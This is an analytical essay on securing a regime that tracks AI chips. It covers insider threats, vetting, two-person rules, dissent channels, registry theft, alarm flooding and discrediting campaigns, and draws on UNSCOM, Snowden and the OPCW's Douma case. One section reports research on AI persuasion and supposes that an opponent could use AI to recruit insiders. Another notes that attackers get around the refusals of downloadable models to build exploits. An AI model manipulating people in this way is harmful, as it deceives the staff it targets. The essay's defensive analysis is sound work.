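Most insiders have mixed motives. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan (2014), describes Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow. Investigators attributed his decision to money, low self-esteem, a fascination with espionage and a belief that he would get away with it. Measures against bribery would therefore deter some insiders who also act from conviction.

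### What the insider believes

A registry clerk who is loyal to another state will probably behave much like a bribed one. He may copy inspection schedules or close queries for years, and he needs secrecy. He is most likely to give himself away through his contact with that state's agents.

Other insiders may object to chip tracking itself. They may think it gives a government too much power to watch private companies, or that limiting other countries' computing power unfairly holds back their science and medicine. An employee with either view might publish the registry or write firmware that lets chips evade location checks.

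An employee may also think that the regime is too weak, and leak an embarrassing failure or stage a chip diversion to prove it. Bunn and Sagan describe two possible precedents. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania to draw attention to poor security, hoping for a reward. Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who died before any trial, probably posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, mainly to renew interest in the danger of anthrax. Someone like this might be the most zealous person in the office, so a manager who looked only for sympathy with smugglers would miss them.

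All these beliefs have reasonable defenders, so a regime should judge employees by their actions, not their beliefs. Suppose an engineer discovers that the location software secretly records customers' work. She can argue with her manager or resign, which is lawful dissent. Giving the evidence to an inspector general or another authorised body is whistleblowing, which the law usually protects. Giving secret documents to a newspaper is often a crime, though the public may benefit. Changing the firmware so that every chip sends false replies is sabotage, because it disables the checks on smugglers as well as on the customers she meant to protect.

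### The spies inside UNSCOM

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) worked from 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. National governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries, so many inspectors had another employer at home.

UNSCOM installed cameras at Iraqi sites from 1993, and at first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built and maintained this system were intelligence operatives, and that they had put hidden antennas in the relay stations to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their forces. Most of these messages had nothing to do with forbidden weapons, and UNSCOM had not agreed to the interception. UNSCOM's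 director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer, who told UNSCOM very little about his work, and the US government eventually recalled the colonel.

Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM at the time, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. American spokesmen neither confirmed nor denied it, but they did confirm a separate operation, requested by UNSCOM, to intercept the radio traffic of Iraqi security services. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States gave UNSCOM the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

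The technicians were loyal employees of their own government. The officials behind the operation told Gellman that they had weighed the risk of discrediting arms control and judged discovery unlikely. But UNSCOM's staff noticed mysterious bursts of radio signals, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters.

Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and these reports gave it evidence. Iraq had already stopped the inspections in August 1998, months before the first reports, but the reports made it harder to send the same organisation back. The Arms Control Association wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors entered Iraq only in 2002. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that Iraq worked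 on forbidden missiles while the inspectors were away.

The Security Council tried to make the new commission independent. Under a United Nations plan (2000), most of the staff would be UN employees, recruited from as many countries as possible and barred from taking instructions from any government. Governments could give the commission intelligence but would get none back, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*. The drawbacks of independence were that the UN now had to pay the salaries and that the commission lost experience, since about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left.

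Chip inspections would create the same temptation. An inspector's testing device could also copy customers' files, and a landmark server near a foreign data centre could hold other equipment. If an intelligence agency used either, the host government could truthfully call the regime a cover for spying. An international regime should adopt UNMOVIC's one-way rule and let an engineer from another country examine any equipment it installs. Intelligence agencies may then share fewer tips, because they would get nothing in return.

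### Snowden and the second administrator

Edward Snowden worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He had been a system administrator, a job that requires wide access to files in order to move, copy and repair them. In 2013 he left with a large number of secret documents and gave them to journalists, including Gellman. He identified himself within days of the first articles and said he wanted the public to judge surveillance programmes it knew nothing about.

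The security company Sophos puts the number of documents at 1.5 million and says that Snowden talked colleagues into giving him their passwords. Snowden has denied tricking his colleagues. There is no public evidence that anyone paid him.

People still disagree about whether Edward Snowden was right. American officials say that he damaged intelligence work, and prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. His supporters point out that a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the mass collection of Americans' phone records, one of the programmes he revealed. Both claims could be true. A chip registry would have to guard against an administrator with the same kind of access, whatever their reasons, because a smuggler could use a published customer list as easily as a journalist could.

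In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. The rule was one of 40 measures the NSA planned, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017). A report by the DOD Office of Inspector General (2016) examined how well the agency had carried out seven of them. The NSA had at least partly completed four, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. But Government Executive (2017) reports that it had not fully introduced technology to monitor privileged users (those with administrators' powers). It had also not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorised to transfer data. Motherboard adds that the NSA had no reliable list of either the privileged users or the people authorised to transfer data when Snowden left.

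A chip registry should require a second administrator to approve each bulk export, permission change, log deletion and use of removable storage. A rule against entering the machine room alone doesn't stop an administrator from copying files over the network from his desk. If 20 administrators each made ten requests for approval a week and each request took a colleague 15 minutes to check (illustrative figures), the checks would take 50 hours a week, or between one and two full-time jobs. The greater inconvenience would be at night, when the registry would need two administrators on call to repair a fault.

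### How nuclear reliability programmes work

Nuclear operators try to identify unreliable people before and after hiring them. Before hiring, investigators check a candidate's identity, criminal record, debts, past jobs and foreign ties. In the US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, which covers people with access to nuclear weapons and the most dangerous materials, supervisors, doctors and security officials then review each person every year, and staff take random drug and alcohol tests. A manager can immediately take someone off sensitive work as a precaution, and the removal does not by itself reduce their pay. The most sensitive tasks require two authorised people to be present, each of whom must know the work well enough to notice a wrong step.

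Bunn and Sagan compiled ten lessons from past failures, several of which warn against trusting vetting programmes too much. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992, so vetting when he was hired could not have detected a decision he had yet to make.

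Continuing evaluation depends on colleagues who report what they notice and managers who act on it. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, he had told colleagues and superiors for years that he approved of suicide bombing, yet his official evaluations were all positive. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, some superiors feared that disciplining a Muslim would look discriminatory, and his transfer would soon make him another base's responsibility. The army kept more detailed notes about him locally, but its practice was to destroy such notes when an officer moved. A chip regime that rotates inspectors between regions should pass serious warnings about them to each new region.

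Insiders also know how the safeguards work. Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Staff at a Russian institute switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because emissions from a neighbouring building triggered it that day, so any employee would have known when to steal something. In a study of 120 types of seal, researchers defeated every one without detection, in about five minutes on average. If a regime relies on seals to protect crated servers, inspectors should therefore open some of the crates even when the seals look intact.

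Managers also should not assume that insiders work alone or that staff follow the rules, and they should rehearse their response to a breach. They also need honest security tests. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the guard company told its officers up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target, and collected bonuses for the results.

### Two disloyal people among two thousand

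Even a good screening test has trouble finding something rare. Suppose that 2 of a regime's 2,000 employees are disloyal, and that a test catches 80% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5% of loyal ones. These figures are illustrative, and probably generous to the test. It will flag on average

$$0.8\times2=1.6$$

disloyal people and

$$0.05\times1{,}998\approx100$$

loyal ones. Only about one flagged person in 63 is disloyal, and there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two passes.

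Investigating about 100 people for 200 hours each would occupy 12 or 13 investigators for a year. Dismissing them all would cut the regime's staff by a twentieth. The test would have to flag fewer than one loyal person in 1,000 for false suspects not to outnumber true ones.

A second, independent test of the flagged people, with the same error rates, would leave about five loyal suspects and 1.3 disloyal ones. This shorter list is much more useful, but the chance that at least one disloyal person escapes detection rises to 59%. The tests may not be independent either, since someone who has learned to deceive one interviewer can probably deceive another. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look or a temporary requirement for a second signature on that person's work, not dismissal.

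Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the saboteurs had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand. The same arithmetic weakens this as evidence for monitoring, because the study covered only saboteurs and can't show how many harmless employees had caused similar concern.

### When both people agree

A two-person rule protects against an employee who acts from conviction only if the second person doesn't share that conviction. Let $q$ be the chance that one employee would break the rules for a cause, and $r$ the chance that her partner would then go along. The chance that both break the rules is $qr$. If $q$ is 1% and the partner's views are unrelated to hers, $r$ is also 1%, so the chance is 1 in 10,000. If she can choose a friend who shares her politics, $r$ might be 30%, and the chance is 30 times as high. These percentages are illustrative.

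In 1984 two Sikh bodyguards of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi conspired to kill her after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. Bunn and Sagan note that the security service had reorganised her protection to guard against outsiders and had not expected an attack from within. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database they cite. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

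A regime can lower $r$ by choosing partners at random and from different backgrounds. Mixing nationalities helps against loyalty to one state and against a government pressuring its own citizens. Someone from a different company has less reason to protect the sales of their partner's employer. If the two partners report to different managers, no single manager can order both to look away or punish the one who objects.

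Each task has to include people from different countries. UNSCOM as a whole was multinational, but Americans built and maintained its relay stations, and the colonel and the engineer who clashed worked for the same government. Mixed pairs also need a common language and permission to see the same secrets, and some governments will refuse to give foreigners that permission.

Pairing officers from different countries helps less against beliefs that people share across borders, such as opposition to surveillance. It does not help when someone threatens both officers. In Northern Ireland in 2004, a bank required two managers to open its vault together, so robbers took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. For the most damaging actions, such as releasing the whole registry, requiring approval from a minimum number of officers in several countries is safer than relying on any pair.

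### Could AI recruit insiders?

An opponent might use AI to win over a regime's staff. The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. Champion debaters moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and the AI raised it by about 21p.

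The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only matched debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

These experiments don't show that an AI could recruit an insider. The participants had agreed to take part and risked at most £1, whereas an engineer would risk prison and her colleagues' trust. The AI's influence on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An opponent who needs help for a year would have to keep persuading the insider, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations can maintain the effect.

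AI may be more useful for finding discontented employees than for changing loyal ones. An opponent could use AI to hold long conversations with all 2,000 staff, which would take too many human recruiters, and then send a person to the few who seemed receptive. Staff could report any of these conversations, so the regime should make reporting a strange online acquaintance easy and free of blame.

### What suspicion costs

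Continuing evaluation requires employees to tell their employer about their debts, health and relationships. These files would be valuable to a blackmailer, so the regime should store them separately from the registry and delete what it no longer needs.

Vetting also slows hiring. If it delayed BIS's 40 proposed new officers by six months, and each would have made 147 checks a year, BIS would lose about 2,900 checks, more than it completed worldwide in fiscal 2025.

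Excluding people by nationality or family background is a poor way to reduce the risk of foreign loyalty because it removes far more loyal people than disloyal ones. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 employees have relatives in the opponent's country, and one of the two disloyal people is among them. Members of this group are then nine times as likely as other staff to be disloyal, but excluding them all would remove 199 loyal people, probably including many who know the opponent's language, and would leave the other disloyal person in place. Gandhi refused to remove Sikh guards from her house because it would contradict her claim to be secular. Sikh guards later killed her, but a ban would have treated every Sikh guard as a potential assassin. It would be better to consider individual circumstances, such as a relative in custody, and offer the employee different work until the danger passes.

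Mistaken suspicion can ruin the person accused. American prosecutors accused Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, of stealing weapons designs to help China. They never proved it in court, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. Colleagues who watch such a case may leave or stop reporting their own mistakes.

Employees may also stop criticising the regime. If managers treat an engineer's complaint about weak location checks as a sign of disloyalty, the next engineer will keep quiet about a real flaw. Evaluations should record threats, unexplained contacts and broken rules, but not opinions about export controls.

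### Giving dissent somewhere to go

A protected dissent channel lets staff challenge a decision without going through the manager who made it. It might prevent some leaks by giving a worried employee a realistic chance to correct the problem lawfully. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, lets employees file a formal differing opinion, which a panel reviews.

There is little evidence that such channels reduce leaks. In the study of computer sabotage, 92% of the cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan therefore recommend complaint procedures that visibly lead to action, but they say nobody knows how much discontent contributes to the most serious insider crimes. Fair treatment may also calm an employee who feels slighted, but it won't satisfy one who acts from conviction, such as the belief that the whole programme is illegal.

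Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and superiors, but the NSA says it found only one email, which asked a legal question. As a contractor, he had weaker legal protection than a government employee. An internal channel might not have satisfied him anyway, because he wanted the public to decide.

The US State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971. In 2017 about 1,000 diplomats used it to oppose President Trump's restrictions on travel from several Muslim-majority countries. A draft of their message leaked, and the White House press secretary said they should accept the policy or leave. Formal protection for dissenters does little good if staff expect their leaders to respond like that.

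In a chip regime, employees should be able to attach a written objection to any inspection result or closed query. An office outside their chain of command would have to answer within, say, 60 days. If it didn't, the employee could go to an oversight committee cleared to see the secrets involved. An inspector who thinks managers have buried a violation could use this process, and so could one who thinks the regime spies on customers. A complaint of the first kind preceded leaks from the chemical-weapons inspectorate. Unlike paid informants, dissenters would receive no reward, so nobody could accuse them of objecting for money.

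If the 2,000 employees filed 40 objections a year and each objection took 50 hours to examine (illustrative figures), the work would require little more than one full-time person. A disloyal employee could file objections to slow an investigation, so an objection should not postpone an inspection or stop anyone from revoking a key. The office could publish how many objections it received, how quickly it answered them and how many changed a decision. Employees would have good reason to stop filing objections if none ever changed a decision.

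## Information attacks: stolen data, false alarms and discrediting

An opponent who can't recruit anyone inside a tracking regime can still steal a copy of the registry, overwhelm the monitors with false alarms, or publish documents that make them look dishonest. The international chemical-weapons inspectorate faced foreign hackers, leaks from its own staff and a hostile member state within little more than a year, and chip inspectors should expect similar problems.

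### Stealing the registry

A thief who copies a registry leaves the original in place, so the monitors may see one unusually large search by an authorised account, or nothing at all. The thief then knows which data centres abroad hold American AI chips, and the number and model of the chips in each.

A smuggler could use the map to find sites that inspectors rarely visit. A hostile government could use it to choose buildings to spy on or sabotage, or to bomb in a war. So even owners with nothing to hide from BIS would have good reason to want the registry kept secret. A leak would also do lasting harm because owners can't move their data centres, whereas the regime can replace a stolen inspection schedule the same day.

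Part of this map is already public by accident. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found exposed monitoring tools that revealed each chip's model and unique identifier without requiring a password, according to The Vanguard USA. Lava collected this data from just over 2,000 internet addresses and could also see that nearly 60% of the chips were idle at the time. A registry would be more useful to a thief because it would be complete and verified.

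The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would reveal less than the data companies already collect, such as power readings that can show when a customer is training a model. This is true for any single chip, but the locations of every company's chips together reveal far more than one company's power readings. The Fund adds that the location data would stay with the companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This avoids creating one central target, but it also lets the companies' own staff decide which evidence is credible.

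The best protection is to collect little data and store it in separate places. A location check needs a chip's identity and the region where it should be. CAIS Action Fund puts the precision of these checks at about 50 miles, so the people who run them don't need a street address. An inspector needs the address, but only of the site she is about to visit. The regime could keep chips and regions in one database and owners and addresses in another, with a third table to link them.

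If a thief had, say, an independent 2% chance of breaking into each of the three in a year, he would have about a 6% chance of stealing at least one and a 0.0008% chance of stealing all three. Both figures are wrong if the same administrators or the same flawed software run all three. A thief could also guess some of the links, since few companies own 10,000 chips in one part of Malaysia. An investigator with an urgent alarm would have to wait for someone to approve the link, perhaps for an hour if approving officers were always on duty.

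The registry could also contain a few invented data centres. If a stranger asked about one of them, or it appeared in a leaked file, the monitors would know that someone had copied the data. Giving each agency a slightly different set of invented entries would show whose copy had leaked. These entries would have to be hidden from the software that selects sites for inspection, or inspectors would waste trips looking for sites that don't exist.

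AI has made break-ins easier for outsiders during 2026. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes two projects, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, that find unknown flaws in widely used software and publish descriptions of them. Models that anyone can download are also getting better at security tasks, and attackers can get around their refusals. SemiAnalysis considers it trivial for criminals to turn a published description into a working attack with such a model. That may be too strong for a well-defended target, and defenders can use the same tools to find their own flaws first. But a registry that takes a month to install security updates now gives less skilled attackers a month to exploit the published flaws. Installing updates within days would mean more interruptions and the occasional faulty update.

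### Flooding the monitors

If a regime checked a million chips a day and 0.01% of the checks failed for innocent reasons, it would have 100 false alarms a day. At 0.1%, it would have 1,000. In fiscal 2025, BIS carried out about five end-use checks a day across all types of products.

An opponent can cause more false alarms without going near the smuggled chips. He can flood honest data centres' connections with junk traffic, so that their replies arrive late or not at all, or he can plant false leads in public. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026) describes an advert for 80 servers, containing 640 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the reseller offered to send to Russia through Hong Kong. The research firm WireScreen could not confirm that any of the reseller's shipments contained restricted chips. There is no sign that the reseller wanted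 to distract anyone, but an opponent could post a hundred such adverts in an afternoon, and each might take inspectors days to check.

The monitors then see a long queue of alarms in which one from a real diversion looks like the rest. Suppose smuggled chips raise one alarm every day. If inspectors check five of 100 daily alarms at random, they have a 79% chance of checking at least one of the real alarms within 30 days. With 1,000 alarms a day, the chance is 14%. The staff also learn that most alarms are false. A manager may then make the system less sensitive to reduce the backlog, which helps the smugglers even after the flood of false alarms stops.

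Alarms should be triaged so that scarce staff deal with the most serious ones first. Software should begin by grouping alarms that may share a cause, because one damaged cable can disconnect 10,000 chips. Then it should repeat the check. If innocent failures were independent from day to day, a chip with a 0.1% daily failure rate would have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing three days in a row, and a million chips would produce such a false alarm about once in three years. Real failures are not independent, since a broken cable stays broken, but repeating the check still removes many false alarms. Three days may be enough to put servers on a plane, though, so the monitors should not wait when a large group of chips stops responding.

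The software can rank the remaining alarms by the number of chips, the length of the silence, the owner's record and outside evidence such as power use. A smuggler who learned the ranking rules would remove a few chips at a time from sites with good records, so the regime should also follow up some low-ranked alarms at random. If staff examine 5% of these alarms and a smuggling operation causes 20 of them in a year, there is a 64% chance that staff examine at least one. The random sample can also be used to estimate how often the ranking misses diversion. If staff follow up 300 low-ranked alarms at random and find no diversion, the monitors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of low-ranked alarms involve it.

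Most follow-ups could consist of calling the landlord or checking the power bill. With 100 low-ranked alarms a day, examining 5% of them for two hours each would take a little over two full-time staff.

The regime also needs a limit on repeated excuses. Under the location checks described earlier, an inspector would visit after a month of silence, but a computer with copied keys could prevent this by answering once every three weeks. A site could also blame maintenance in March and its internet provider in April. The regime could let each site explain away three alarms a year, whatever the reasons, and send an inspector after the fourth. If each of 1,000 honest sites had an independent 10% chance each month of a genuine fault that raised an alarm, about 26 would have a fourth alarm within a year. Those sites would bear the cost of an undeserved visit, but could avoid most of these visits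 by paying for a second connection.

### Hackers and a misleading truth in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that its 193 member states obey a treaty banning chemical weapons. In April 2018 it was investigating two politically sensitive cases. In the first, someone had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England, where he lived. In the second, dozens of people had died on 7 April in Douma, on the outskirts of Damascus, in what looked like a chemical attack by the Syrian government, Russia's ally.

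On 13 April, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian intelligence officers who had set up equipment in a car park next to the OPCW's offices and were preparing to break into its wifi networks, according to the Dutch statement in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) reports that the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said it was not the first such attempt.

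The day after the Dutch operation, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a confidential laboratory report on the Skripal samples. It recorded traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but rarely kills them. Lavrov suggested that BZ had poisoned the Skripals, rather than the Russian-developed nerve agent that Britain blamed. The laboratory had found BZ, but the OPCW explained a few days later that it was in a control sample, included to check the laboratories' work. The timing does not prove that Lavrov's information came from hacking.

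Lavrov could mislead outsiders without a forgery because they had no way of knowing what the control sample was for. Chip tracking would have the same weakness. A leaker could publish details of the registry's invented data centres, or of the wrongly labelled servers that supervisors plant to test inspectors, as proof that the records are false. Before running these tests, the regime should give an outside reviewer a sealed list of them and publish the list's cryptographic fingerprint. After a leak, the regime could then show within a day that the errors were deliberate.

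### The dissent over Douma

The OPCW fact-finding mission's final report on Douma, published in March 2019, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no authority to say who was responsible. But three powerful OPCW members, the United States, Britain and France, had already concluded that Syria was responsible and fired missiles at Syrian targets a week after the deaths, before the inspectors reached the site.

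In May 2019, a group of academics and activists who doubted the attack published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Al-Bab (2019) quotes its conclusion that there was "a higher probability" that people had placed the two gas cylinders by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene. Later that year, WikiLeaks published emails and drafts from the investigation. Business Recorder's *Chemical warfare watchdog defends Syria report* describes how Russia and its allies used the leaks to support their claim that the attack was a pretext for Western air strikes.

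The critics' best argument concerns toxicology. In June 2018, members of the mission consulted German military toxicologists. According to Maté (2026), a journalist who has campaigned on the subject for years, the toxicologists thought chlorine could not explain the deaths, because the victims had apparently collapsed at once, in piles, with heavy foaming at the mouth. The final report mentioned neither this opinion nor the trip to Germany. Brendan Whelan, the inspector who wrote most of the first draft, complained to Arias about the omission. Whelan (2026) writes that he spent months trying to get a meeting and that the director-general instructed staff "to not engage with this person". He also objects that the official who screened his requests had represented France at the OPCW when France joined the air strikes.

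The OPCW replied that the dissenters had seen only part of the evidence. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) points out that Whelan left in August 2018, after confirming in writing that he agreed with the mission's interim report. Henderson was never a member of the mission and had only a minor supporting role. The mission did most of its analysis in the months after Whelan left, when it consulted three independent experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Henderson had not seen their assessments, the witness interviews or the laboratory results.

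The inquiry into the leaks interviewed 29 people, but both inspectors declined to give evidence. It concluded that Henderson had misled university professors into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them, then given them a USB drive containing highly protected material. It also concluded that he had shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it, and that Whelan had discussed confidential information with staff after leaving the OPCW. It could not establish that either man had given the assessment to the website. Individually marked copies, like the varied registry entries, might have settled that question. It announced more confidentiality training, yearly staff declarations and a review of the rules, but no way for experts to have their disagreement recorded in a published report.

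A separate OPCW team spent two years investigating who was responsible. According to OPCW (2023), the team examined 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, and computer models of the gas and the falling cylinders, and tested several possible explanations. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. Maté objects that the toxicologist the team consulted assessed only selected witness accounts and did not explain the foaming.

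The evidence for a chlorine attack is much stronger than for a staged one. The 2023 attribution report combined many kinds of evidence and tested alternatives, while Henderson's study covered two cylinders and offered only a probability. Whelan's own draft had not ruled out a chemical attack. But the mission's final report should have described the German opinion and explained why the mission reached a different conclusion. By leaving it out, the OPCW let its critics present a real disagreement among experts as a hidden truth. The 2023 report could not fully replace an outside review, because an OPCW team wrote it and it came almost five years after the deaths.

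The leak inquiry then embarrassed the OPCW a second time. Whelan challenged his punishment before a tribunal that hears employment disputes at international organisations. In late 2025 it ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000. Al-Bab, which is highly critical of the dissenters, notes that the case did not concern what happened in Douma, but Whelan's supporters said he had been vindicated. Maté put more emphasis on a statement in the OPCW's legal filings that the toxicologists' information "was not included in the Final Report". That statement confirms the omission, but not the motive Maté alleges. A chip tracking regime that punishes a leaker carelessly could likewise draw more attention to the leak.

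UNSCOM, the earlier commission in Iraq, lost credibility because some of its equipment apparently was used to spy for the United States. The OPCW case is more worrying for honest monitors, because it shows that they can reach a well-supported conclusion and still fail to convince many people.

### The accusation against the H20

Chip tracking drew accusations before any government had made it compulsory. At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip that the company sold in China within American export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that unnamed American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

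The accusation combined a plausible claim, that Nvidia was tracking its chips, with a much more serious one, that the chips could be shut down remotely. The tracking claim was easy to believe because members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act two months earlier. The regulator's statement offered no evidence of a remote shutdown mechanism, but outsiders could not easily rule one out, because nobody can prove that a chip with billions of parts contains no hidden switch.

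Then, in December 2025, Nvidia introduced its location software, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install it themselves, as Tom's Hardware notes, so it does not contradict Nvidia's denial. But a Chinese buyer who remembered the accusation might reasonably have thought half of it had come true. A company that expects to track chips later should say now what it will measure and what it will never be able to switch off, and let foreign laboratories examine the hardware.

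It is hard to tell how much trust the accusation destroyed. By 2026 the Chinese government broadly discouraged purchases of American AI chips, but Tom's Hardware attributes this to a wish to build up domestic suppliers such as Huawei. The government also made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese companies were still repairing and using banned Nvidia chips during the H20 inquiry, according to OECD's *China Faces AI Chip Security Risks Amid Nvidia Export Controversy* (2025). In April 2026 a server with eight B300s cost about $1 million on China's grey market. Fear of a hidden switch evidently did not deter those buyers, though a ministry or an army might be more cautious.

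### Ambiguous evidence from Chinese networks

Open evidence can also mislead without anyone forging it. Lava found the 32 B300s among 4,724 Nvidia chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The total included 374 chips of the restricted Blackwell generation, mostly in groups of eight, as in a server. Lava warned that traffic could have passed through China from elsewhere and said its finding did not establish any violation of export controls.

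Tom's Hardware was less careful, announcing in a headline that there were illegal chips inside the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company that Lava's post did not name. Nvidia drew the opposite conclusion, saying that recent court cases involved "less than one half of one percent" of controlled products and that smuggling was "a nonfactor". But court cases cover only the schemes that investigators detected. Nvidia also mentioned tens of millions of chips in approved countries, and half a percent of 20 million would be 100,000.

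Stronger public evidence appeared a month later. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg found a serial number in Chinese filings that showed a company had pledged a rack of 72 restricted chips as security for a 96 million yuan loan. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified the maker as Gigabyte and gave a matching model. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack.

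A borrower could have pledged a rack that it did not have. Still, a lender has reason to check its collateral, and a serial number gives investigators a lead that an internet address may not. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 2.6% within about a day of the report, so someone who planted a convincing false story could profit by betting on a fall.

### What to publish and when

A regime can make discrediting harder by announcing its standards of evidence before it accuses anyone. The OPCW's "reasonable grounds" is one such standard, but a single phrase does not tell the public how much evidence lies behind it. A chip regime could use three grades:

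| Finding | Minimum evidence | What the monitors publish |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained | One lead, such as an internet address or an advert | The number of such leads, without names |
| Probable diversion | A specific chip or server number, supported by a second source | The finding, after the owner has had a chance to reply |
| Confirmed diversion | The chip itself, identified by its key or by an inspector | The owner, the evidence and any dissent |

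Under these rules, Lava's chips would count as unexplained and the Shanghai rack as a probable diversion. The monitors would sometimes have to stay silent about a company they strongly suspected. Giving an owner time to reply also gives it time to move chips, so the monitors should inspect before asking for a reply.

Each published finding should include any dissenting expert opinions and the majority's reply. Opponents will quote the dissents, and an inspector loyal to another state may write one just to help them. But a dissent already published beside the majority's reply would make a much weaker story than a leaked one. To discourage empty objections, the rules could require dissenters to identify the evidence they think the majority misread.

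For serious accusations, outside reviewers should see the whole file and publish a judgement on whether the evidence supports the finding. If five experts each spent 40 hours per case on ten cases a year, they would work 2,000 hours in total, a little more than one full-time job. The review might delay publication by a month, which matters less if enforcement goes ahead in the meantime. It also adds five people who could leak. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak would rise by about five percentage points. The reviewers should come from several countries and, unlike the investigators of the OPCW leaks, should not owe their jobs to the head of the regime.

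Attackers can also forge documents. The regime can sign its final reports so that forgeries lack a valid signature. Signing every draft and email would be a mistake, because thieves could then prove that what they stole was genuine. The most awkward forgery is a real stolen file with one page changed, because the obvious way to refute it is to publish the real page. If the regime gives the outside reviewers a digital fingerprint of each case file when it closes the case, they can confirm which version is authentic without releasing it.

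Openness helps monitors answer accusations quickly, but the OPCW also had good reasons for secrecy. It hid the names of witnesses to protect them and the names of experts to prevent outside interference. In a chip case, a photograph of a serial label could reveal which warehouse worker took it. The regime should publish its error rates, the number of checks it makes and a general description of its methods, since smugglers gain little from these. It can release inspection dates some months after the visits. It should withhold informants' identities, secret keys and exact site locations from the public indefinitely, and show them to the reviewers only when a case depends on them. The monitors will then be unable to answer some accusations in public, so they will need to have earned enough trust beforehand for people to accept the reviewers' word.

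## Redundancy: when several checks fail together

A tracking regime would normally combine a registry, location checks and inspections so that one might detect a diversion the others miss. For example, if each check missed 20% of diversions and the three failed independently, the chance of all three missing a given diversion would be $0.2^3$, or 0.8%.

Checks on the same chips are rarely fully independent. Four of the five safeguards in the Super Micro case relied on evidence that Company-1 supplied or controlled, so Company-1 could defeat all four by lying.

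### The arithmetic of shared failures

Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to allow for common-cause failures. It assumes that a share $\beta$ of each check's failures come from causes that disable every check at once, and that the rest happen independently. If each of $n$ checks fails with probability $q$, the chance that they all fail is about

$$M=\beta q+\big((1-\beta)q\big)^n.$$

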